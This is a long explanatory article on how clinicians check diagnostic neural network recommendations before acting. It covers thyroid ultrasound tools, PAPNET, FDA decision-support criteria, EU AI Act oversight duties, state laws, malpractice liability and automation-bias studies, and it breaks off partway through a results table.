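# Expert review of diagnostic neural networks before action, and its limits in real time

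## What does it mean to check a diagnostic network before acting on it?

A diagnostic neural network is a computer program that takes information about a patient, often a medical image, and estimates how likely a disease is. Most are advisory systems, which recommend a diagnosis or a next step but take no action themselves. A clinician looks at the recommendation and decides whether to follow it. People call this step expert review, human oversight, or keeping a "clinician in the loop".

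*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, The BMJ, 2026) describes an ordinary case. An endocrinologist (a specialist in glands and hormones) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound, finds a nodule and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer, and the endocrinologist must decide whether to biopsy it. Accepting the flag could mean unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, justifying the decision not to biopsy and reassuring the patient. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag and the tool was right, the cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

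The disagreement is routine in medicine, though the software is still fairly rare in clinics. In March, the American Association of Clinical Endocrinology (AACE, 2026) reported that thyroid-nodule tools cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are not widely used.

### From the image to the biopsy

Before deciding on a biopsy, the endocrinologist moves the ultrasound probe, freezes a frame that shows the nodule and starts the program. The network converts the brightness values in that frame into a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more suspicion of cancer. The program then compares the score with a threshold, which its maker typically fixes before release, to decide whether to show a warning. A score of 0.71 would trigger a warning if the threshold were 0.50, but not if it were 0.80. An endocrinologist who disagrees with the program may therefore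 be disagreeing partly with someone's earlier decision about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a cancer.

The endocrinologist then reviews the warning, weighing it against everything else known about the patient, and decides whether to order the biopsy. In the usual thyroid biopsy, a thin needle draws cells from the nodule and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. According to AACE, no AI tool has clearance for that examination, so a person makes that later judgment too. This review comes just before the action because a wrong recommendation does harm through the action that follows it.

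The first step, getting the image, can affect how accurate the program is. *The human variable* (Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues, 2026) discusses a trial in which 20 people, from medical students to experienced physicians, each scanned the same five patients and then ran S-Detect, a commercial program for thyroid ultrasound. Among the experienced physicians, the program's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. With only five nodules, each one changes the accuracy by 20 percentage points, so these figures can vary widely by chance. Still, the patients and the program were the same every time, so the differences presumably came from how each physician held the probe and which frame they chose.

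### What the network is and how it learns

*An overview of the use of artificial neural networks in lung cancer research* describes neural networks as efficient models for regression or classification, which means estimating a number or choosing a category. The name comes from neuroscience, but the networks used in medicine are not meant to copy the brain in detail. In practice, a network is a very long formula made up of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum (one common choice turns negative sums into zero) and passes the answer to the next layer. The last unit's output is the score. The weights are the network's parameters, and an imaging network can have many millions of them.

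Nobody writes those parameters by hand. Training sets them. The developer collects images with known answers, for instance 1 for a cancer and 0 for a benign nodule, and starts with random weights. The training program runs an image through the network and measures the error, the gap between the score and the known answer. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges the weight in the direction that shrinks it:

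$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $E$ is the error and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many rounds of these updates, the scores fit the training images well, and the developer tests the network on images not used in training. The trained network is a large collection of numbers, with no written rule about ragged edges or calcium deposits that an endocrinologist could look up and dispute.

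What reviewers can check depends heavily on whether the network's parameters change after training. A locked model's parameters stay fixed in use, so the same input always gives the same output. A continuously learning system keeps adjusting its parameters from new cases while clinicians use it, so a frame that scored 0.71 on Monday might score 0.45 on Friday. Schumann, Gupta and Liu (2010), in *Application of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems*, warned that such changes limit what conventional validation can establish.

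Checking a diagnostic network before acting on it involves two easily confused problems. The first is checking a single recommendation in the time available, which is a problem for every advisory system, even one whose parameters are fixed. The second is verifying a system that changes between checks. An endocrinologist who spots a wrong flag on one nodule can correct that error, but learns very little about whether last night's parameter changes made the network worse on other patients' nodules.

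### Measuring whether the network is right

Showing that a recommendation was wrong requires a better answer to compare it with. The reference diagnosis is the best answer available later, which may be a biopsy result, the patient's outcome over the following years, or an expert panel's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

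Neither of these is quite what the endocrinologist wants to know. The flag is already on the screen, and the question is how likely cancer is given the flag. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. It depends on the two other measures and also on how common the disease is among the people the system sees (the prevalence, $p$):

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

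A hypothetical network has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. In a clinic where 50 of every 1,000 nodules are malignant, it would flag 45 cancers and 190 benign nodules, so about 19% of its flags would be correct. In a referral centre where 200 of every 1,000 are malignant, the same network would flag 180 cancers and 160 benign nodules, so about 53% of its flags would be correct. A clinician who has only the maker's sensitivity figure can't tell which situation applies.

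A 19% chance of cancer might well justify a biopsy. A reviewer who thinks a nodule is probably benign can therefore disagree with the flag but still agree with the recommendation to biopsy it.

### What makes a review independent

In an independent review, a clinician makes their own judgement of the case and of the grounds for the network's recommendation before acting on it. To do this, the clinician needs at least the patient's data, the ability to form a view without the network, and the freedom to disagree with it.

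The endocrinologist in the BMJ case can move the probe to see the nodule from another angle, feel the neck, and ask about family history, while an image classifier may have only a single frame. If a reviewer received only the classifier's score, their agreement would add almost no information. But even the endocrinologist's check is only partly independent, because they also made the image. A poor frame can mislead both the person and the program, and then their agreement looks more reassuring than it is.

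The simplest way to form a view without the network is to do so before seeing its output. In the thyroid trial, each participant graded the nodule on EU-TIRADS, a European scale of suspicion that guides decisions about biopsy, then ran S-Detect on it, and could then revise the grade. According to Athreya and colleagues, participants changed their biopsy recommendation 11 times. Four changes corrected a missed lesion and seven made a correct recommendation wrong. Average accuracy went from 69.8% to 69.3%. Only one of the five nodules was malignant, so the trial can't settle whether the program helps. I'd take the method more seriously than the result, because everyone had committed to a first answer and the investigators could therefore see exactly what the program changed.

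Judging a nodule before seeing the program's output protects a reviewer from its influence, but it can also make the reviewer less likely to heed a correct warning. Athreya and colleagues point out that people who re-grade a nodule straight away may stick to their first answer.

Freedom to disagree depends partly on the consequences of disagreeing. In the BMJ case, the endocrinologist may override the flag, but doing so brings paperwork and possible liability. Duke Health's *Comment* on a paper in npj Digital Medicine by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Freedom to disagree involves the last two. Knowledge and time are separate requirements, and a clinician with all the data and full permission to object may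 still not have ten minutes to assess the output. Toro-Tobon doubts that clinicians can reliably oversee a network on top of caring for patients.

### PAPNET, an early medical example

Cervical screening put these ideas into practice in the 1990s. In a Pap smear, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory worker searches the slide for abnormal ones. The work is tiring, and people miss some. *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service* (Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt, 1996) cites estimates that 10–20% of results are false negatives, some because the sample didn't include the abnormal cells and some because the reader overlooked them.

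PAPNET, from the American company Neuromedical Systems, used a neural network to look for cells that readers had missed, and the FDA approved it on 8 November 1995. A technician read each slide first, and only slides without visible abnormalities went on to the computer (University of Florida, 1996). The Sydney laboratory where Farnsworth and colleagues worked sent its slides to Hong Kong for scanning. An automated microscope photographed each slide, a first classifier picked out candidate images, and the network chose the 128 highest-ranking ones. These came back on disk or tape, and a cytologist (a specialist in reading cells) viewed them on a monitor and checked the original slide under the microscope if anything seemed suspicious. The network never issued a diagnosis, and Neuromedical's chief executive compared it to a computer spellcheck (*Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, The Spokesman-Review).

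According to FDA figures in the same newspaper report, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal smears in a test of 1,247, a measured sensitivity of 97%. Over 40% of the smears in that test were abnormal, compared with about 6% at the Sydney laboratory, so the test is little guide to how often a PAPNET alarm would be right in ordinary work.

Over about eight months in 1995, a Sydney study used the PAPNET neural network to rescreen 54,658 smears that human readers had called normal. Cytologists reclassified 266 of them as abnormal, including 17 as high-grade, the most worrying changes short of cancer. Biopsy confirmed 15 of the 17, a positive predictive value of 88%. (Of the other two, one was a lower-grade lesion and one patient was lost to follow-up.) The 88% reflects the combined performance of the network and the cytologists, since a person made every call. The study can't provide a sensitivity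 figure, because women whose smears passed both readings did not go on to biopsy, and nobody knows how many lesions both readings missed.

Farnsworth and colleagues also reported that cytologists got through an average of 126 slides a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 by microscope alone. Individual cytologists took between 10% and 90% of their cases back to the microscope for a limited recheck. They were using the same system in the same laboratory, which suggests that "a human reviews the images" can describe very different amounts of reviewing.

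PAPNET's safeguard was that a person first read the whole slide unaided. This also made the system expensive, because a laboratory paid for a full human reading and then for the machine. Cantley, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, think PAPNET never won market acceptance partly because it was a costly device for rescreening negative slides and raised sensitivity only slightly. The FDA's record shows the approval as withdrawn on 4 June 2009.

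### Advisory, supervised and autonomous use

Later cervical systems saved labour by giving the human reader less to do. Diagnostic systems can involve people to three different degrees. In advisory use, nothing happens until a clinician acts. In supervised use, the system's output takes effect unless a person who is watching steps in. For example, a program might file chest X-rays as normal after an hour unless a radiologist objected. In autonomous use, the output takes effect without anyone looking at the case.

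Cantley and colleagues report that AutoPap, a rival of PAPNET, had FDA approval from 1998 to clear some negative slides autonomously, with no manual review. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, is harder to classify as advisory or autonomous. It selects 22 fields of view on a slide for a technician to examine. If they look normal, the slide needs no further screening. A person has then reviewed the case, so the system is advisory in form, but nobody has looked at the cells outside the 22 fields, and the machine's decision to exclude them was final. The technician can disagree with what the system shows, but can check what it leaves out only by screening the whole slide.

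The newer Genius system, from Hologic, shows a gallery of 30 images and keeps the entire specimen available on the same screen, so readers can at least look beyond the gallery. When Cantley and colleagues tested it on 319 cases, readers matched the reference diagnosis 62.1% of the time with Genius and 55.8% of the time with a microscope. One of the paper's authors worked for Hologic. The reference diagnosis is also weak, because it was the original human reading of a different slide from the same sample and was not confirmed by biopsy. The paper cites two earlier studies in which readers agreed exactly with an expert diagnosis in only 55% and 63% of cases. Some readings counted as errors in such a comparison may therefore be correct, where the original reader was wrong.

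### Why networks stayed advisory

The practice of having a person check a network's output before acting on it has roots in safety engineering. Engineers who build software for aircraft or weapons have to produce a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This was difficult to do for neural networks. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, complained that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems, and no way to specify precisely what a network should do. The lack of a specification is hard to solve because people often use a network when they can't write one. For example, nobody has a complete written definition of what a malignant nodule looks like on ultrasound.

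In 2001 Lisboa surveyed safety-related uses of neural networks for the UK Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator. Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, cited that survey as an extensive review of the field and observed that networks had remained in advisory roles. They attributed this to the lack of a convincing safety argument for any greater role.

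Developers can check a system by testing or by analysis. Testing means running the system on many examples and counting the mistakes. Analysis means examining how the system works to show that certain dangerous outputs can't occur. With a conventional program that controls a drug pump, an analyst can read the code and trace every path that leads to a dose. With a typical network, Kurd and Kelly argued, the behaviour is spread across the weights in a form that nobody can interpret, so developers fall back on test sets. A test set gives an overall error rate but doesn't identify which future patient will get the wrong answer, or why. Kurd and Kelly made the same complaint about combining several different networks, which improved test results but left engineers just as unable to say what each network was doing. They suggested that designers might have to restrict networks to make them analysable,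 for example by letting them learn during development but not in use.

Human review seems to have stood in for a proof of safety. This is an inference from Kurd and Kelly, whose evidence for the general pattern is essentially Lisboa's survey, but it fits PAPNET, which found suspicious cells, was approved only for quality control, and left every decision to a cytologist. No such proof has appeared since. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, reported that engineers still considered it impossible to prove such systems acceptably safe in safety-critical decisions. Researchers at York have since published AMLAS, a method for building safety assurance into the development of machine-learning components, as the University of York's *New process to help tech firms develop safer AI* describes. It gives developers a more systematic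 way to assemble their evidence, but it does not provide a guarantee about an individual patient.

A diagnostic network that only gives advice still poses a safety problem. Kurd and Kelly define safety-critical software as software that contributes directly or indirectly to a hazardous state, and a recommendation that leads an endocrinologist to skip a needed biopsy contributes indirectly. Since the reviewer has to catch such errors, the safety argument is only as good as the evidence that reviewers do catch them.

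## What do laws and regulators ask of the clinician's check?

The main US and European rules set no figure for how many of an advisory system's errors clinicians must catch, though a regulator might reasonably ask for one if the system's safety depends on that check. Under US federal law, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician could review the grounds for its recommendations. The European Union requires human oversight in addition to device regulation. Some US states put duties directly on practitioners or insurers, and malpractice law determines who pays when the check fails.

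### The four US criteria

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, explains how it reads the text. The guidance isn't binding, but it tells makers where the agency plans to enforce the rules. To qualify, software must meet all four criteria:

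1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

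Software that fails any one of these is a device and comes under FDA oversight, which can include clearance or approval before sale. Device status does not mean the FDA has banned the software or found it unsafe.

The FDA reads "recommendations" in Criterion 3 narrowly, to mean options for a clinician to weigh, so software that gives one specific diagnosis or directive fails the criterion. Since January 2026, however, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

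### Why image-reading networks are devices regardless of review

In the US, a clinician's review, however thorough, doesn't exempt most networks that read scans, slides or heart tracings from regulation. The law exempts some software that a clinician can independently review, but software that analyses a medical image or a physiological signal fails criterion 1 for that exemption.

The FDA counts ultrasound, X-ray, CT and MRI scans as medical images, along with images that clinicians acquire for pathology or dermatology. Its examples of analysis include finding the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The thyroid program in the BMJ case would therefore be a device even if the endocrinologist spent an hour reviewing every flag. A new PAPNET would also be a device, although cytologists made every decision.

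In one of the FDA's examples, a program analyses an abnormality in an image and gives the clinician a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The FDA lists only criteria 1 and 2 as failed, and it tells readers to assume that an example satisfies any criterion it doesn't mention. The program is therefore a device, even though on that assumption the clinician gets real options and can independently review the basis for them.

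The FDA treats signals the same way. Software that detects an irregular rhythm in an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) fails criterion 1. Software that reads five successive intervals between heartbeats from a patient's record also fails, because the FDA considers repeated measurements a pattern. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor does not. The agency admits a continuum between the two.

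The line depends on what goes into the software, so similar networks can be treated differently. A network that reads a mammogram can't escape device regulation, but one that reads a radiologist's written statement that the mammogram shows a suspicious lesion might, because the statement is medical information. This makes some sense, since the radiologist who wrote the statement has already interpreted the image. But the network that reads the statement could still give bad advice, and protection against that depends on criterion 4.

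### What a maker has to show for independent review

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four kinds of information, though a maker may use another approach if it achieves the same end:

- The purpose of the software, including which professionals should use it and for which patients.
- The inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
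- A plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. This covers the general method (machine learning is an acceptable answer), the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether those patients resemble their own.
- Information about the particular patient alongside each output, including any input that was missing, corrupted or unexpected.

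This is easiest to supply when the software applies written rules. In one of the FDA's examples of software that meets its criteria, a program matches the record of a patient with kidney failure against practice guidelines and lists treatment options. The clinician can open the guideline, find the relevant criterion and check that the patient meets it. The clinician cannot check a trained network this way, because it does not apply a written guideline.

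The FDA doesn't ask makers to explain individual weights, but a score alone probably wouldn't be enough. In another example, a program reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and suggests follow-up options. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its use isn't urgent. It still fails criterion 4 because the maker doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details on whether the development and test data were independent, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation.

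A maker could answer the last complaint by displaying the factors that moved the score most. The guidance sets no standard for how faithfully such a display must reflect what the network computed, so a clinician might review a plausible summary of the basis for the score instead of the actual basis. The same worry applies to large language models, which can produce fluent reasons on request. According to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the FDA's transcript of an 11 March town hall, software built on such a model may meet criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review.

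Criterion 4 concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible. It doesn't require proof that busy clinicians read the information or that reading it helps them reject wrong advice, so a maker could meet it with excellent documentation that nobody opens. The guidance says some developers may need usability testing. An official who was asked at the town hall what this testing should look like said the agency had no specific recommendations, although it may request the results if it doubts that a product qualifies.

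### Urgency and the 24-hour example

The FDA also holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task does not meet criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The only source it cites for this increase is a conference paper from 2004.

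Before January 2026 the FDA also counted urgency against software under criterion 3, but its officials explained at the town hall that urgency now matters only for criterion 4. The new leniency applies only to software that fails criterion 3 alone, so a program that fails criterion 4 because of urgency doesn't qualify. The change also gives a clearer reason for the rule, since a clinician may have to treat an urgent recommendation as an order even if it isn't one.

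The FDA's main example starts with a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. It uses weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The program fails criterion 3 because it gives one specific output, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements where a single output is clinically appropriate. The clinician can recheck the blood pressure, look up the study behind the score and discuss treatment at the next appointment.

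If the same program, with the same inputs, instead predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA considers that it fails criterion 4 because the clinician doesn't have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. This version is a device and remains a focus of oversight, even if it is as accurate and well documented as the other.

The guidance has several pairs like this, in which a small change moves a program into the group the FDA means to regulate. In their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) name the criterion that each changed version fails.

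| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Changed version that it does intend to regulate | Criterion the change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts risk for the next 24 hours | 4 (no time to review) |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 (no time to review) |
| Estimates 90-day and one-year risks after a lung transplant | Predicts death in surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 (no time to review) |
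| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image itself | 1 (analyses an image) |

The cardiovascular example does not set a 24-hour limit. Aneesh Deoras, one of the officials at the town hall, said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail criterion 4. Use in acute care does not by itself determine whether software meets the criterion, either. But the FDA classes as time-critical a program that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements, without mentioning any time horizon.

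"Time-critical" has no numerical definition. The agency's reasoning depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the grounds for the software's output, given when they must decide and how long the review takes. Both differ from how far ahead the software predicts. A warning about tomorrow might leave an hour to read a one-page summary, while a program based on a dozen clinical trials might require more reading than a ward doctor can fit into a week. Makers have to argue case by case that clinicians have enough time, and some will probably get it wrong.

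Classifying urgent software as a medical device doesn't give the clinician more time. A doctor responding to a sepsis alarm has the same few minutes either way. But the classification lets the FDA demand evidence of the program's performance before it is sold. That evidence partly substitutes for the review the doctor can't do, though it can't show whether a particular alarm is false.

The FDA may give more weight to supervision in future. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text or images. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to grade risk by how much a device does on its own and how serious an error would be. The proposal would treat a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from an autonomous one. The discussion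 paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. Generative AI devices are already in development, though. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that two programs that draft chest X-ray findings for a radiologist to review received Breakthrough designation this year, which speeds up development and review but is not permission to sell.

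### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Careful review by clinicians does not exempt the maker from regulation under European law.

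These duties cover three of the four conditions for oversight that Duke Health listed, but not time. A hospital might have to provide time as part of the "necessary support", but neither article sets a minimum or has an equivalent of the FDA's rule on urgent decisions.

Article 14 also doesn't require a person to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, it generally forbids action on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it has no similar rule for medical diagnosis. A hospital could arguably comply by having trained staff monitor a system and step in when something looks wrong, which is supervised rather than advisory use.

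A diagnostic network falls under these rules if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. The rules don't apply to such products yet. They were due to take effect by August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 August 2028. (High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027.)

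The legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards. A maker who follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, which is valuable when the law uses words as open as "effectively oversee". European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others are still in development, so a maker has no official standard yet for showing that a radiologist can oversee its network effectively.

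The Omnibus does not change the wording of Article 14, but it could change how much of the article applies to medical devices. A new provision lets the European Commission limit specific requirements, including those on oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify the cases by 2 August 2027. EU device law already covers risk management and user errors but has no separate article on human oversight, so the Commission seems less likely to limit Article 14 than the rules on risk management, though this is a guess until it acts.

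The legislators moved machinery to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements mostly don't apply directly. They did not move medical devices, so the full high-risk framework applies to those directly (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems a fair description so far for human oversight of medical devices.

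A network already on the market before 2 August 2028 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the recitals apply this test to each type and model. A hospital could therefore use a locked model marketed in July 2028 for years without Article 14 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Whether this deadline covers a public hospital may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

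A separate proposal could reduce the number of networks that Article 14 covers. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to EU device law that would put some software in a lower risk class, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). If a diagnostic program dropped far enough to need no outside assessment, it would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category for products, and Article 14 would no longer apply to it. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

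### State laws on practitioner review

The FDA's criteria and most of Article 14 address the maker, but Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, sets rules for the clinician. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they act within the scope of their licence, review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and tell patients they use AI.

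This is close to a legal duty to check, but it applies to the record. A practitioner who reads, corrects and signs an AI-written note has reviewed the record, even if they haven't formed their own view of the scan. The statute also doesn't say how long the review should take or require it before treatment, so in an emergency a doctor could act on the recommendation and review the record an hour later.

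California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is often listed with these laws, but it applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to decide whether to pay for care. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. An insurer can't leave the decision to deny coverage for the endocrinologist's biopsy to a network, but the law doesn't govern how the endocrinologist uses the thyroid program. It goes further than the Texas law in one respect, because it requires a person to make the decision, while Texas requires a person to review the output.

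### Who is liable when the check fails?

None of these rules directly settles whether a clinician owes a patient compensation. In the United States, that depends mainly on state malpractice law. The patient must show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation, and that this caused harm. Neither following the computer's recommendation nor using one's own judgement is a defence on its own.

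In the thyroid case, suppose the program wrongly flags a benign nodule and the endocrinologist orders a biopsy that causes a serious bleed. The endocrinologist is probably not liable if a competent colleague would also have ordered the biopsy, but could be liable if the nodule was plainly harmless. Now suppose the flag is right and the endocrinologist overrides it. The decision may still have been reasonable if the ultrasound gave a competent specialist good reason to see a benign cyst. But the patient's lawyer can show the jury a warning that the endocrinologist dismissed.

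Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that this kind of law encourages physicians to follow AI only where it agrees with standard care. A physician who departs from standard care on a program's advice takes a legal risk if the patient is harmed, while one who keeps to standard care is fairly safe even if the program's unusual advice would have been better. On this view, physicians can use the network to confirm a decision but seldom to justify an unusual one. The standard could change if following a particular program became normal practice.

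Jurors may not apply the standard as neatly as lawyers describe it. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), US adults read randomly assigned versions of a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The lung-cancer case showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

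Radiologists whose AI had also missed the abnormality did not fare clearly better than radiologists who had used no AI. Participants judged radiologists more harshly for overriding a correct flag. They were more lenient when told how often the system raised false alarms, at least in the brain-bleed case. This makes sense because if only 19% of a program's flags are correct, as in the low-prevalence clinic described earlier, a competent clinician has to override most of them, and a juror who sees only the one override that went wrong has no way of knowing this.

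Participants in this experiment read a vignette and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, look at the scans and deliberate together. The experiment also didn't test how jurors judge clinicians who follow wrong advice, since every radiologist in it had missed something. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, came closer to testing this in an earlier experiment. They described a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient was then harmed. Participants judged physicians more leniently for accepting advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the system advised a non-standard dose, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect physicians.

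The two experiments suggest that overriding a network carries more legal risk than following it when the network turns out to be right or was recommending standard care. This matters because an independent review requires that the clinician be free to disagree. An endocrinologist who doubts a network's flag knows that an unnecessary biopsy rarely leads to a lawsuit and that a missed cancer often does. The endocrinologist may therefore be better off ordering the biopsy even when it is wrong for the patient.

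Patients can also sue the maker, but US law makes this harder for some devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many claims under state law. Most imaging software reaches the market through clearance, a less demanding process that leaves more room for such claims. Even then, the maker of an advisory system can argue that its product only made a recommendation, which a clinician was supposed to check. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective program can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims against the doctor.

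## How often does a clinician catch a wrong recommendation?

Regulators and courts assume that a clinician who checks a network's recommendations will catch a useful share of the wrong ones. In experiments, clinicians have caught from about 20% to a little over 60% of them, depending on who reviewed them and where the errors came from. Whether a given share is good enough also depends on how many correct recommendations the clinician rejects.

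### An example with 10,000 patients

Suppose a network screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1% (100 people) have the disease. Its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients, so 90 of its 585 flags are correct. The network clears the other 9,415 patients, including the 10 ill patients it missed.

A clinician who reviews only the flags can't find any of those 10 patients, because the network didn't flag them. Dismissing 80% of the false alarms would still spare 396 healthy people further tests, but each correct flag the clinician dismisses adds another undiagnosed patient to the 10.

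A clinician who reads all 10,000 cases can find some of the missed patients. Catching 80% of the misses would leave 2. If the word "clear" on the screen makes the clinician search less carefully, and the catch rate falls to 30%, 7 remain. Wrongful overrides change the picture again:

| What the clinician reviews | Misses caught | Right flags overridden | Ill patients left undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
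| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Flags only | 0% | 10% | 19 |
| Every case | 80% | 0% | 2 |
| Every case | 30% | 0% | 7 |
| Every case | 80% | 10% | 11 |
| Every case | 30% | 10% | 16 |

A clinician who catches 80% of the network's misses but overrides one in ten of its correct flags would leave slightly more ill patients undiagnosed than the network alone. The network alone, however, would send far more healthy patients for tests.

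In general, suppose the network misses $M$ ill patients and correctly flags $R$. If the clinician catches a share $c$ of the misses and overrides a share $o$ of the right flags, the number left undiagnosed is

$$M(1-c) + R\,o$$

Review lowers that number only if $o < cM/R$. In the example, a clinician who catches 80% of the misses must override fewer than 8.9% of the correct flags for review to help, and one who catches 30% must override fewer than 3.3%. This limit falls as the network's sensitivity rises. If sensitivity rose to 99%, the network would miss one patient and flag 99, and the limit for the clinician with the 80% catch rate would be only 0.8%.

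How often a clinician catches a network's errors depends on how much her own errors overlap with them, as well as on her general accuracy. Suppose the network misses 10 of 100 ill patients, and a radiologist working alone finds 80 of the 100. If her misses were independent of the network's, she would find about 8 of the 10 it missed. But both may struggle with the same faint or unusual cases, and her 80 could then include only 3 of those 10, with the other 77 being patients the network also found. Their errors can coincide because a case is hard for everyone, or because the network's output sways the clinician.

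### When investigators choose the errors

To measure how much the output sways clinicians, investigators usually take cases with known answers and give wrong advice on some of them. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each one. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

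A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, looked at false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, once with an AI system's marks and once without. Some marks pointed at harmless features of normal arteries. In both experiments the investigators grouped the readers by experience:

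| Readers | Mammograms graded correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms graded correctly: wrong suggestion | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable: no AI | False-alarm scans rated unremarkable: with AI |
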